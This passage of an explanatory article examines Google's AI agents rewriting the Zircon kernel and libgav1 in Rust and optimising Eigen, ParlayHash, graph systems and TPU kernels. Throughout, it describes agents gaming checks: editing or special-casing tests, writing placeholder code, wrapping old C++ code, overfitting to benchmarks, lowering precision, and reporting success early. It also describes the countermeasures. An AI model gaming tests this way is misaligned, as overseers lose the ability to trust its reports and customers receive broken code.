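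Finally, the software's maintainers have to accept a repair. According to Trail of Bits, 466 of the 2,036 potential bugs its initiative reported (about 23%) have a fix merged upstream, and another 213 have a fix awaiting a decision. The other 1,357 are listed as "reported + confirmed". The three groups add up to exactly 2,036, so this last group probably consists of all reports without a proposed fix, confirmed or not. The total also includes reports that reviewers closed, so the number of real bugs may be well below 2,036.

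## Rewriting the Zircon kernel in Rust

According to Cornelißen, Google's agents turned the remaining C++ code in Zircon, the kernel of the Fuchsia operating system, into about 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. This was the largest migration to Rust in Google's November results. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could contain memory errors, so moving a project to Rust can remove whole classes of these errors, while fuzzers and bug-finding agents locate them one at a time.

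### Why memory errors matter in a kernel

Fuchsia is a general-purpose, open-source operating system with a microkernel written in C++, as PT SWARM's *A Kernel Hacker Meets Fuchsia OS* explains. A microkernel handles only the most basic jobs, such as passing messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it, much like ordinary programs. Google's first-generation Nest Hub, a smart display, became the first device to run Fuchsia in May 2021, according to PhoneArena's *Google hard at work to let Fuchsia run Android apps natively*.

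A memory error in an ordinary program usually affects only that program, but one in the kernel can affect any program on the device, because the kernel can access all of their memory. Suppose one processor is reading a message in the kernel when a program on another processor closes the message's channel. The kernel frees the message's memory and gives it to a password manager. The first processor still has the old address, so it may read a password. A C++ compiler accepts code with this error. In Rust, every piece of data has an owner, and the compiler rejects code in which a reference could outlast the data.

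Another common error is writing past the end of a reserved area of memory. If the kernel reserves 64 bytes for a name and a program sends 70, C++ code without a length check overwrites the next six bytes of memory. Ordinary Rust code checks the length as it runs and stops with an error called a panic. A panic in a kernel usually crashes the device, so the bug is still serious, but an attacker can't use the six bytes to take control.

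Fuchsia's programming language policy lists frequent security bugs from memory errors as a drawback of C and C++, and memory safety as an advantage of Rust. Yet in July 2026 the policy still allowed Rust almost everywhere in Fuchsia except the kernel, which it reserved for technologies with a track record in production operating systems.

### What unsafe code leaves unprotected

The Rust compiler can't check everything a kernel has to do. To set a timer, for example, the kernel may have to write a number to a fixed address, but the compiler has no information about the hardware there. Rust therefore lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which Fuchsia's guidance calls "a dangerous but sometimes necessary escape hatch". Inside the block, programmers can use raw memory addresses and call functions written in other languages, but they must make sure the addresses are valid.

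The code that handles Rust panics in Zircon contains two such blocks. When a panic occurs, Fuchsia's handler passes the address and length of an error message to the kernel's existing panic function. If the length were too large, that function would read beyond the message, and the compiler would not detect the error. Similar risks arise wherever Rust and C++ code interact. Fuchsia (2026) has a build rule for Rust components that provide functions to the kernel's C++ code, and those functions are also marked "unsafe".

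A good translation keeps such blocks few and small. One change to Zircon translated a ring buffer from C++ to Rust. A ring buffer is a fixed area of memory that one part of a program fills while another empties it. The Fuchsia developers kept the design of the C++ interface but avoided unsafe copying when the buffer reads and writes data.

An agent could also translate the C++ code pointer by pointer and put most of the result in unsafe blocks. Such a kernel might compile, pass its tests and boot, but still contain many of the old memory errors. The proportion of unsafe code is therefore one of the most useful numbers Google could publish about the new kernel. Each percentage point would correspond to about 8,000 lines. Cornelißen doesn't give the proportion, and readers could measure it from Fuchsia's public code only if that code included the finished rewrite.

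### How the Rewrite pattern limits shortcuts

Cornelißen describes two main rules in Google's Rewrite pattern. The agents start on a module (a part of the program with its own job) only when the modules it depends on compile. Their code must then pass the program's original test suite, which the agents may not change.

A small invented kernel with three parts shows what the rules do. A lock lets only one processor at a time change shared data. An allocator hands out free memory and uses the lock to avoid giving two processors the same block. A message channel stores each message in memory from the allocator.

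| Module, in order of work | Depends on | Shortcut an agent might try | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Nothing | Change the test so that two processors may hold the lock at once | The agent may not change the test |
| Allocator | Lock | Return the same block of memory every time | The original test requests two blocks and checks that they don't overlap |
| Channel | Lock and allocator | Write a placeholder allocator so that work can begin early | The real allocator already exists |

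Without the first rule, three agents might start on the three modules at once. The agent working on the channel would need an allocator before one existed in Rust, so it might write a placeholder that always returns the same block. A test that sends one message and reads it back would pass, but in real use a second message would overwrite the first. Under the Rewrite pattern, the agent doesn't need a placeholder because the allocator is rewritten before the channel.

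The order of work is not enough by itself, since a placeholder can compile too. The agent responsible for the allocator could write the same fake, and the agents working on the channel would then build on it. Only the allocator's test would reveal the problem. It is unclear whether a module must pass its tests before Google's agents start on the modules that need it, or only compile. Waiting for the tests would keep more errors from spreading but leave agents idle longer.

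Some modules also depend on each other. For instance, the allocator might report errors through a log that needs memory from the allocator, so neither can be translated first. A team could translate both together, or keep the C++ log until the Rust allocator is ready. The ring buffer is an example of the second option, because Fuchsia's developers intended the Rust version to work alongside the C++ one.

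The kernel's build system can enforce further rules. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to send a message. Fuchsia's developers added a check that compares the inputs and outputs of each Rust function handling a system call with the official definition. If they differ, the kernel does not compile. In another change, the developers introduced a more convenient Rust type for reporting errors but kept the old four-byte format because existing programs rely on it.

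### Why agents should not control their own tests

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini studied the problem behind the second rule. They changed the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any agent that passed had exploited the tests. Agents did this by editing the tests, writing special code for the tested inputs, and redefining equality so that a comparison would succeed.

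Write-protecting the tests prevents only the first of these tricks. In the invented kernel, an agent could write an allocator that alternates between two fixed blocks, which would pass the test with two requests but fail on a third request. The Auditor's job in Google's May team was to find this kind of code. Such code would be harder to write if the agents could neither read nor edit the tests.

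Cornelißen recommends that other software teams adopt the basic idea even if they don't use Antigravity. They can make test files read-only or flag every change to a test for human reviewers. Read-only files are safer for a two-week run, because a reviewer who sees a changed test only at the end may have to discard everything the agents built on it.

But an honest agent sometimes has a good reason to change a test. A C++ test may directly check an object's layout in memory, which can differ in a correct Rust version. Under a strict rule against changing tests, the agent has to reproduce the old layout, perhaps with unsafe code, or ask a person to decide. If Zircon's tests stayed in C++, the new Rust modules also needed functions that C++ code could call, so a rule that protects the tests may have increased the amount of unsafe code.

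### What the agents produced in two weeks

A quarter of Zircon was already in Rust when the two weeks began. The Rust code the agents wrote passes all of the kernel's unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The kernel also boots on hardware with an ARM processor, the kind used in most phones.

At 800,000 lines in fourteen days, the rewrite averaged about 57,000 lines a day, or 40 a minute. This is fast but not unique. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents moved 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. GitHub took three months to migrate the software behind its Copilot agents. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of production Rust, almost the same size as the Zircon code. The two periods are not directly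 comparable, because GitHub's work led to code in production, whereas Google's led to a kernel that passes its tests.

The two weeks also don't include all the preparation. In an undated change, Fuchsia's developers added a switch for linking Rust code into Zircon and noted that the kernel contained no Rust at the time. The change's review number is lower than some in the release notes of 22 July 2026, so it was probably written before then. On 29 June, Abdulla Kamar posted to *rust-users*, a Google Groups mailing list for Rust programmers on Fuchsia, asking for permission to use an experimental Rust feature "to support writing the kernel in Rust". The first quarter of the kernel was therefore probably rewritten in Rust within a few months. Agents may have written part of that as well.

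Google had already presented the project on 30 September, when Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon. At the time, agents were moving more than 800,000 lines of C and C++ in Zircon to Rust. The news in November was that the kernel passed its unit tests and booted.

It is unclear how the two line counts relate. The September figure describes the old C and C++ code, and Cornelißen's describes the new Rust code. If the agents wrote 800,000 lines for the remaining three quarters, the whole kernel would have about 1.07 million lines, assuming Rust and C++ need a similar number of lines. If 800,000 is the size of the whole kernel, the agents wrote only about 600,000 lines in the two weeks.

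Google also raised the model's maximum answer length from 64,000 tokens to one million, Hałas (2026) reported in the Polish magazine iMagazine. At an assumed twelve tokens per line, 800,000 lines come to nearly ten million tokens, so the model still could not write the kernel in one answer. Writing those lines once would cost about $100 at the announced price of $10 per million output tokens. The actual cost must have been much higher, because agents also read old code, reason, run tests and rewrite what fails. The much smaller operating system from May took 2.6 billion tokens.

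### Whether the new kernel is in use

There is no public evidence that Google has merged the complete Rust kernel into Fuchsia or shipped it on a device. In September Google promised to audit the code automatically and manually, and to test it in emulation (software that imitates the hardware), before any of it went into production. Antipov (2026), in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси*, adds that the code would go through ordinary code review. Cornelißen mentions neither a merge nor a release when describing the November results.

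The public code gives some idea of how far the project had got in summer. On 26 August, Fuchsia's main branch, the shared version that developers work from, contained a file that made the build system compile four Rust components for the kernel. According to a comment in the file, the kernel did not use them yet. The kernel section of Fuchsia's July release notes doesn't mention a move to Rust.

These records are older than the November announcement, so Google may have merged the code since. It could also be keeping the new kernel in an internal copy while engineers examine it. A device gets none of the Rust kernel's protection against memory errors until that kernel arrives in an update.

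### What unit tests and a successful boot can miss

A unit test for Zircon might create a channel, send a message through it and check that the same message comes out. Thousands of such tests can catch many translation errors, especially in code that always gives the same output for the same input. Much of a kernel's behaviour also depends on timing.

For example, Fuchsia's July release added a "critical" class of threads, which take priority over other threads with deadlines when the processors are overloaded. A unit test can confirm that the kernel chooses the critical thread first, but not that an audio thread runs within two milliseconds on a busy device. If the Rust code takes slightly longer to switch between threads, the sound may stutter even though every unit test passes.

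Faults that depend on two processors acting at almost the same time are harder still to find. If such a fault occurs once in a million uses of a channel, a test that uses the channel 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A device that uses channels 1,000 times a second would hit it about every 17 minutes on average. Rust prevents some of these faults, because ordinary Rust code doesn't let two threads change the same data without coordination. It doesn't prevent deadlocks, where one thread holds lock A and waits for lock B while another holds B and waits for A.

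Another feature in the same release would be particularly easy to translate with a subtle error. It lets a program mark a short sequence of instructions that has to start again if the kernel interrupts it. An error in the new kernel might show up only when an interruption falls between two particular instructions. A test would have to cause interruptions at many points, or run for a very long time, to find it.

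Fuchsia supports this feature on x86 and RISC-V processors as well as on ARM. A kernel needs separate code for each because they handle interrupts and memory differently, so booting on ARM hardware provides little evidence that the x86 and RISC-V code works.

Booting also doesn't show that a kernel is secure or ready for production. *Ginux* describes a kernel that a single coding agent wrote in eleven days, mostly in Rust. It boots a version of Rocky Linux far enough for several users to log in, but Kurtzer notes that it has had no independent security audit and does not claim that it is ready for production. The Google team's result is stronger because Zircon has an established test suite and a long-used C++ version to compare with, but a boot alone would not show that.

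Security flaws can go unnoticed because normal programs never try to exploit them. For example, the translated kernel might lack the check that stops a program from writing to memory it is only allowed to read. The device would still boot, and normal programs would still work. A unit test would find the flaw only if it attempted the forbidden write. The Rust compiler would accept the code because the missing check is a mistake in the kernel's logic.

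Ubuntu's move to Rust versions of basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, shows that this is a practical problem. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the new tools, none of them for memory bugs. The rewrite left or introduced these problems even though the tools were small programs with well-known behaviour.

Google's engineers could look for such differences by running the same long series of system calls, including forbidden ones, on the old and new kernels and comparing the results. This resembles the differential fuzzing that Google's security team used for giflib, but it is harder for a kernel because interrupts can arrive at different moments in two correct runs, as with the processor simulator.

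### How long human review would take

At an assumed reading speed of 200 to 400 lines an hour, reviewing 800,000 lines would take a person 2,000 to 4,000 hours. This is useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Ten engineers reviewing for four hours a day would need 50 to 100 working days. Google would need 50 to 100 such engineers to finish within two weeks, as the agents did.

The review would cost $200,000 to $400,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. It would go faster where the code is repetitive or contains comments and blank lines, but comparing every function with the C++ original would add time. The estimate excludes time for fixing errors and checking the fixes.

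Google could save time by having people concentrate on the riskiest parts, starting with unsafe code, and leaving more of the rest to automatic checks. Fuchsia's *Unsafe code in Rust* sets rules for all new or changed unsafe code, and developers can request a review by a randomly chosen specialist. If 5% of the new kernel were unsafe, reading those 40,000 lines would take only 100 to 200 hours.

The reviewers would also have to read some of the surrounding code. An unsafe block may copy a message correctly as long as another function, written entirely in ordinary Rust, supplies the right length. If that function returns a length that is too large, the block will read past the end of the message.

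## Rewriting the libgav1 video decoder

The other published example of the Rewrite pattern is libgav1, which is smaller than Zircon and much easier to check. According to Cornelißen, agents rewrote it in about 170,000 lines of Rust, and the new decoder's output matches that of the C++ original bit for bit. The first version took four times as long as the original. The rewrite became faster than the original only after the agents got tools for measuring speed and a target to reach.

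### Why a decoder is easier to check than a kernel

A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so storing every frame of a video in full would take nearly 200 megabytes per second. Formats such as AV1 save space by storing most frames as changes to earlier ones. One instruction might be to copy a block of pixels from the previous frame, move it three pixels left and brighten part of it. The decoder carries out these instructions and passes the finished frames to the video player.

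The AV1 standard defines the result of each instruction in whole-number arithmetic, so correct decoders cannot round differently and should turn the same valid file into exactly the same pixels. A kernel has no comparable output, because two correct runs can differ when an interrupt arrives at a different moment.

Agents can use this to locate errors by decoding a test video with both programs and comparing the results frame by frame. If the first difference is in frame 212, the new decoder either handled that frame wrongly or kept incorrect data in memory from an earlier one. This method is much like the lockstep comparison with Spike, but with the C++ decoder as the reference.

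The comparison has to be exact because small errors can spread from frame to frame. A viewer wouldn't notice one pixel that is slightly too bright, but later frames may copy it, and after a few seconds the error could be a visible smear.

The decoder is harder to protect against cheating than the processor simulator in one respect. Google could keep Spike away from the agents, but agents that translate libgav1 have to read its source code. They could cheat by writing a thin layer of Rust that calls the old C++ functions, which would pass every comparison. Building and running the new decoder on a computer without the old code would expose this.

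### What the agents did about the speed

If the original decoder took 10 milliseconds per frame on some device, the first Rust version would take 40. A video at 30 frames per second allows only 33 milliseconds per frame, so playback would stutter even though every pixel was correct.

A direct translation can easily lose this much speed. Decoders repeat the same few operations on millions of pixels, and programmers speed them up with SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions, which process a whole row of pixels at once. Rust code that handles pixels one by one produces the same picture much more slowly. Rust's length checks can slow it further if the program repeats them for every pixel.

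Cornelißen reports that the agents received profiling tools along with the speed target. A typical profiler interrupts a program about a thousand times a second and records which function it is in. If 60% of the records fall in the function that smooths the edges between blocks, that function accounts for about 24 of the 40 milliseconds, and doubling its speed would save 12 milliseconds. Doubling the speed of a function with 2% of the records would save only 0.4 milliseconds. Without a profiler, an agent could spend hours on code that has little effect on the total time.

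Even experts can misjudge which changes will make a program faster. Prossimo's *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust* gives an example from rav1d, a Rust version of another AV1 decoder, dav1d. The developers changed how the program chooses between versions of a function for different processors. The new method had worked well in many other programs, but profiling showed that it made rav1d slower. They went back to the old method, though they weren't sure why the new one was slower.

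The target also matters because a profiler always has some function at the top of its list, so an agent can't use it to judge when the program is fast enough. Since the agents got the tools and the target together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The agents also had more time to work on the code, which may have helped by itself.

### What "20 to 30 percent" means

Cornelißen writes that the final version was 20 to 30 percent ahead of the original. This could mean 20 to 30 percent more frames per second or 20 to 30 percent less time per frame, which are not equivalent. The table applies both readings to the imaginary device.

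| Version | Time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| C++ original | 10 ms | 100 |
| First Rust version | 40 ms | 25 |
| Final version, if it decodes 20–30% more frames per second | 7.7–8.3 ms | 120–130 |
| Final version, if it needs 20–30% less time per frame | 7–8 ms | 125–143 |

Decoder benchmarks usually measure frames per second, so the smaller improvement is somewhat more likely. Either way, the agents made their own first version about five times as fast.

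In September, Kavukcuoglu had announced a much larger speed-up for the same decoder. According to iMagazine's summary, agents replaced 32,000 lines of low-level SIMD code with Rust and made the decoder 2.7 times as fast. But this was relative to an earlier Rust port by human programmers, not the C++ original. If both figures describe the same final version and similar videos, the human port would have needed around 20 milliseconds per frame on the imaginary device, about twice as long as the original. They may not, since the agents had another six weeks to work on the decoder between the announcements.

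The advantage may also vary a lot from video to video. Halide Compression's *Introducing wpd* (2026) compares wpd, a Rust decoder for WebP images, with libwebp, the C library it is meant to replace. On a single thread, wpd was 1.19 times faster for images compressed with some loss of detail and 2.74 times faster for images compressed without loss. A libgav1 user would want to know what kind of video, which processor and how many threads were used to measure the 20 to 30 percent advantage.

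The new version is faster than libgav1, but it may not be the fastest AV1 decoder. The most widely deployed AV1 decoder is dav1d, which *Let dav2d be* lists as part of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Android, among others. A comparison with dav1d would be more useful to someone choosing a decoder.

### Agents optimise what someone measures

At first the agents had to produce the right pixels but had no speed requirement. Their output was correct, but the code was slow. Once speed was also required, they met that requirement and kept the output exact. A customer who wants fast code from an agent team should therefore include a speed test from the start, or at least plan a second round of work for it.

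The slow first version is not in itself a sign of poor work, since human developers often make code correct before they make it fast. Prossimo's *AV1 Decoder* describes a plan for rav1d in which developers translate the C code automatically, make it pass the tests, and then improve it until it is at least as fast as dav1d. Docs.rs' *rusty_av2d 0.1.1*, the documentation for a Rust decoder of the newer AV2 format, warns that correctness was the only goal and that nobody has measured the speed. But an unsupervised team may report success after the first stage, and the customer may not know that a second is missing.

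Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, offers a possible explanation for the omission. AI companies train coding models on pass-or-fail problems that generally don't test speed. Woolf found that agents can still write very fast Rust when given suitable constraints, with speed-ups of 2 to 20 times depending on the field. Vague requests work less well. In an earlier experiment, Woolf repeatedly asked a model to "write better code", which made the program faster but also added many useless features.

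A speed target may also lead agents to tune the program to the videos in the speed test. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a search engine for text patterns, with access to a public set of benchmarks. The resulting engine performed far better on those benchmarks than on other searches. Its performance on other searches became acceptable only after Luu warned the agent that there was a second, hidden benchmark. The equivalent for libgav1 would be a set of videos that the agents never see.

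Agents could also gain speed by giving up some of Rust's protection. If the length checks in a heavily used function take two milliseconds per frame, an agent can remove them by using unsafe code. The pixels stay the same and the decoder gets faster, so both tests pass, but a damaged file may now make the program write outside its memory. Safer changes, such as checking the length once per row, can also save time, but an agent has little reason to prefer them unless the team also limits or reviews unsafe code.

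Hand-written assembly, the processor's own instructions in readable form, poses the same problem because the Rust compiler can't check it. Prossimo's plan kept dav1d's assembly and connected it to the Rust version. Halide Compression also uses assembly, but lets cautious users build wpd without it. If Google's agents replaced all 32,000 lines with ordinary Rust and still beat the original, that would be more impressive than a 20 to 30 percent improvement alone.

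### The giflib rewrite and differential fuzzing

The giflib rewrite by Google's security team is a useful comparison because giflib is also a decoder, for still and animated images. According to InfoQ, the Rust version is as fast as the C code, so the team either avoided a slowdown like libgav1's or removed it before finishing.

The team compared the two versions by differential fuzzing. An image fuzzer typically generates inputs by changing a few valid files, for instance by flipping a bit, deleting a block or replacing the width with an enormous number. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each file reaches, then make further changes to the files that reach new parts. This lets them test millions of files that no person would think of making.

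Some mismatches have no obvious right answer. For example, a GIF's header might specify 100 rows of pixels when the data ends after 60. The C library might return whatever was in memory for the last 40 rows, while the Rust version fills them with black. A bit-exact comparison counts this as an error in the Rust version, although the C library's behaviour is worse and could reveal private data. Rejecting the whole file would also be reasonable, unless an existing program relies on showing the first 60 rows.

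The best choice depends on how other programs use the library, so a person may have to make it. Once that person writes down a rule, such as "missing rows must be black", the comparison can apply it to every later file.

Differential fuzzing would suit libgav1 as well, since the C++ decoder is available as a reference, but Cornelißen mentions only the bit-exact comparison. AV1 is also far more complicated than GIF, so a fuzzer would need much longer to reach all of the code. SecurityWeek reported that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, covered only about 30% of a project's code on average when the service was six years old. That figure is old, but a long run without mismatches may still leave much of a program untested.

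### Damaged and malicious videos

Bit-exact agreement on a set of test videos is evidence only about the features those videos use. The project page for Google's *libgav1* lists support for AV1's Main, High and Professional profiles, which allow increasing colour detail and precision. If every test video used the Main profile, the tests would miss errors specific to the Professional profile. A good test set covers all three profiles, along with unusual frame sizes and rarely used instructions.

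Test videos are also normally valid files, while an attacker can send any sequence of bytes. Decoders are attractive targets because a phone may decode a video for a preview before the owner opens it. Attackers exploited a flaw in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, that potentially affected billions of devices running programs such as Chrome, Firefox and Signal. Halide Compression argues that the extensive fuzzing of libwebp since then has probably made it safer but can't guarantee that no memory errors remain.

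In ordinary Rust code, most errors of this kind would only cause a panic, but unsafe code is as exposed here as in a kernel. The Hacker News (2025) describes a case very similar to libgav1, in which CrabbyAVIF, a Rust decoder for AV1 still images, had a buffer overflow in unsafe code that could have let an attacker run programs on the device. Google found the flaw before any public release contained it, and Android's memory allocator would also have prevented attackers from exploiting it.

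Panics can also be a security problem. If a messaging app panics while automatically decoding a new video, it may crash again at every restart until someone deletes the message. In a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a researcher describes an AI-assisted search for flaws in Rust software that confirmed 63 findings by triggering each one in the real program. The findings included panics, and two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust image-processing code.

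Some malicious files can exhaust a device's memory even when the decoder's code has no errors. AV1 allows frames up to 65,536 pixels wide and 65,536 high, or more than four billion pixels. A file of a few hundred bytes can declare a frame of that size, and a decoder that doesn't limit the size will try to reserve several gigabytes of memory for it. The old and new versions of libgav1 could behave identically on such a file and both freeze the device. The app's developers have to set the limit on frame size themselves, because one that suits a phone may be too low for a film studio.

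## Faster code: Eigen, ParlayHash, graph systems and TPU kernels

Google itself measured the speed of the new libgav1. For the changes to Eigen and ParlayHash that it reported in August 2026, Google also had to convince the two libraries' maintainers. Google is the only source for the November work on speed, which covered very large graphs and kernels for its AI chips.

### Eigen and matrices with a single row or column

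Eigen is a library for calculating with vectors and matrices (tables of numbers). TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, uses it. According to Eigen's instructions for AI agents, a slowdown in some parts of the library would affect every TensorFlow build and every project that uses TensorFlow. A speed-up in those parts would reach the same builds and projects.

The team's change affects multiplications where one matrix has a single row or column. A general multiplication routine is usually designed for two large matrices. When it multiplies two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, it uses every number 1,000 times, so copying the numbers into a convenient order first adds relatively little time. If the second matrix has only one column, the routine uses each number in the first matrix once, and copying those million numbers may take as long as the million multiplications.

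Such a routine can also waste SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Google's *Vectorized and performance-portable Quicksort* (2022) gives as examples one common instruction set that handles 16 ordinary fractional numbers at a time and another that handles four. If a routine computes 16 columns of the result together but the result has only one, 15 of the 16 places are wasted.

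A fast path is separate code for a special case like this. It can skip the copying and use SIMD along the long side of the matrix. To multiply a row of 1,600 numbers by a column of 1,600, it multiplies the first 16 pairs at once, adds the products to 16 running totals, and moves on to the next 16 pairs. That takes 100 rounds instead of 1,600, plus a few additions at the end to combine the totals. Eigen has two main routines for multiplying a matrix by a vector, because the best direction to work in depends on whether the matrix is stored in memory row by row or column by column.

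Eigen already had part of the fix before the agents started. Since version 3.4, its general routine has switched to the matrix-vector routine when it detects at runtime that one of the matrices is really a vector. The team presumably found cases that this switch missed or handled slowly.

These cases are common in AI. A language model that writes text for one user produces one token at a time, so it repeatedly multiplies large matrices by a single column. *llamafile : ppc64le GEMV forwarding for FP32* describes a special code path for this multiplication in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The code path made the whole program 5 to 15 percent faster on an IBM processor. Modular's *apple_gemv* documents a similar routine for Apple processors, where the standard routine can be slow for single-row matrices. Google's August summary has no corresponding figure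 for Eigen.

The gain also depends on the size of the matrix. A small matrix fits in the processor's cache, a small and very fast memory, so arithmetic takes most of the time and SIMD helps a lot. A four-gigabyte matrix has to be read from main memory, which takes a tenth of a second at an assumed 40 gigabytes per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

Checking the results is harder than for libgav1, because a correct fast path may not match the original output bit for bit. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A routine with 16 running totals adds in a different order from a routine with one, so the test has to allow small differences, but if it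 allows too much, it will also accept real errors.

### ParlayHash and the idea behind Swiss tables

ParlayHash is a hash table, which stores pairs of a key and a value, such as a user name and an account balance. It calculates a number, the hash, from the key and uses it to choose a place in memory, so it can find the value without searching through all the pairs. The C++ package manager Conan lists ParlayHash as a "scalable concurrent hash map" from cmuparlay, a project at Carnegie Mellon University.

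A hash table can assign two keys to the same place. C++'s standard hash table handles this by keeping a linked list of all the entries that belong at each place, as *flat_map internals* (dev::author, 2026) explains. To find a key, the program follows the list from entry to entry. The entries may be far apart in memory, and each jump can take as long as a hundred simple calculations.

Swiss tables, a design from Google, keep the entries in one large array and a one-byte tag for each entry in another. The tag contains seven bits of the key's hash. Suppose a program looks for the user name "marta", whose tag is 53. It loads a group of 16 tags and compares all of them with 53 in one SIMD instruction. If only the fourth tag matches, the program compares "marta" with the full key in the fourth entry and ignores the other 15 entries.

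Seven bits allow 128 different tags, so an unrelated key has a matching tag about once in 128 times. With 16 unrelated keys in a full group, the program makes an average of one unnecessary key comparison for every eight groups it searches. Skipping the other comparisons saves the most time when the keys are long, such as web addresses.

Insertion benefits too, because it starts by checking whether the key is already in the table. The tag array also marks empty slots, so the program can find room for a new entry without reading the entries.

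ParlayHash has to do all of this while other threads are changing the table, a problem that a single-threaded Swiss table doesn't have. If one thread writes a tag before it has finished writing the entry, another thread may find the matching tag and read half an entry. Two threads might also both check that "marta" is missing and then both add it. These faults depend on exact timing, so ordinary tests can miss them, as with Zircon.

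### Twice the insert throughput and 25% less memory

The new version of ParlayHash inserts twice as many entries per second and uses 25% less memory, according to Google. Improving both at once is unusual, because hash tables normally gain speed by keeping more places empty, which shortens searches but wastes memory. *Succinct and Fast Tiny Pointer Hash Tables* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of a new design that show the same tradeoff. One is extremely compact, and the other gives up some of that compactness to achieve up to 89.3% higher throughput than strong competing tables.

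Google's August summary doesn't specify the processor, the number of threads, the size of the entries or how full the table was, and all four can change the result. For example, replacing an eight-byte memory address for each entry with a one-byte tag would reduce the memory per entry by 29% if the entry itself has 16 bytes (from 24 bytes to 17), but by only 6% if it has 100 (from 108 to 101).

The effect of a change can depend on the number of threads. Reducing the time threads wait for each other might double the throughput with 64 threads but make no difference to a program with one. A change that reduces the work per insertion but makes threads compete for the same piece of memory might help a program with one thread but not one with 64.

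The figure is also for insertions alone. Many programs, such as a website that checks the names of returning users, mostly look up existing entries. The table below assumes that in the old version a lookup takes one unit of time and an insertion takes two. It also assumes that in the new version an insertion takes one unit and lookups are 10% slower. The slower lookups are made up to show what an insert benchmark could miss, and there is no evidence that the team's change slowed lookups.

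| 100 operations | Old version | New version | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | 200 | 100 | 50% less |
| Half insertions, half lookups | 150 | 105 | 30% less |
| 5 insertions, 95 lookups | 105 | 109.5 | 4% more |

A program that spends only 10% of its time on insertions would gain just 5% overall.

### What the maintainers' approval shows

Contributors to a project like Eigen submit merge requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers can discuss, send back or accept. Google's August summary doesn't link to the merge requests for the agents' changes or name the reviewers, so it is unclear what the reviewers asked for, how much the team changed in response, and whether a person at Google edited the code before submitting it.

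Eigen's public history does contain similar work. Merge request 2474, for instance, gave the library's code for tensors (tables with more than two dimensions) fast paths for multiplying by a vector. Eigen's record of the change lists Rasmus Munk Larsen as a co-author but has no mention of Google's agents, so it isn't evidence about the team.

Some of Eigen's requirements for a merge request are mechanical. Contributors must use one exact version of a formatting program, and formatting errors are the most common reason merge requests fail the automatic checks. Tests must use the project's own framework. An agent can easily satisfy these rules because a program reports every violation. The instructions also require agents to point out any change in behaviour prominently, which is harder to enforce because an agent may not notice the change.

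Maintainers' approval is more informative about qualities that no program can measure. A maintainer who accepts a fast path has to keep it working for years, on new processors and with new compilers, and so has good reason to refuse fast code that is hard to understand.

The approval also counts for less if the reviewer works with Google. Google has a strong interest in Eigen because of TensorFlow, so such a reviewer would be less independent. The reviewer may also have had automated help. In early December, 12 of the 100 latest changes in Eigen's log came from accounts named eigen-review-bot and eigen-fix-bot, and another change adapted the project's checks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Automated contributions are evidently normal there, so the maintainers probably had some practice in judging AI-written code by the time it became a larger share of their work.

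Errors can survive review even in a mature library like Eigen. One change in the same log fixes 16 defects in Eigen's multiplication routines and related code, and another fixes 15 errors in the tensor code. Nothing links these defects to Google's agents, but the team's fast paths will need the same continuing attention as the rest of the library.

### Trillion-edge graphs

The teams probably used Gemini 4 Argon, since the URL of the Antigravity post on graphs and TPU kernels, which Google Research links to, includes that model's name. The November announcement doesn't establish how much faster the code became or whether Google uses it.

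A graph here is a set of nodes connected by edges. In a social network, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. Storing an edge as two eight-byte numbers takes 16 bytes, so a trillion edges take 16 terabytes. Most servers have less memory than that, so a program usually has to divide the graph among many machines.

The main difficulty is dividing the graph among machines. If a program distributes the nodes at random over 100 machines, about 99% of the edges connect nodes on different machines. Finding the friends of someone's friends then requires constant messages between machines, which may take longer than the calculation itself. Putting people who know each other on the same machine reduces this traffic, but one machine may then get a celebrity with 50 million followers, and the other 99 have to wait for it to finish.

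An agent team can't easily test improvements to such a system because running the full graph after every change would be slow and expensive. A test graph with a million edges takes up only 16 megabytes and fits on one machine, so running it reveals almost nothing about network traffic. A change could make the small test twice as fast but slow down the full system. The team needs test graphs of several sizes, with a realistic number of celebrities, and an occasional run at full scale. The human experts who took part would have been especially useful in choosing the test graphs.

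### TPU kernels

A TPU kernel might multiply two matrices inside a language model. The chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. A good kernel therefore loads a block of numbers into the small memory next to the calculating units and does as much as possible with that block while fetching the next one.

Combining two steps into one kernel can save a lot of time because the intermediate results stay next to the calculating units. Suppose that, as separate kernels, the first step writes two gigabytes of results to memory and the second reads them back. At an assumed two terabytes per second, moving these four gigabytes takes two milliseconds. The combined kernel avoids this delay. An AI company may run the same kernel millions of times a day, so even a small gain can be worth a long search.

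Kernels suit agents better than graph systems do because they are short, run in a fraction of a second, and can be checked against a simple, slow but trusted version of the same calculation. As with Eigen, the check has to allow for rounding, so an agent can cheat by lowering the precision. Switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, roughly halves the amount of data but can change each number by up to 0.4%. If the test allows errors of 1%, the less precise kernel may pass and be mistaken for a major optimisation. A customer who needs the original precision should write it into the task, or test the kernel inside a complete model.

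### Why speed is a good task for agents

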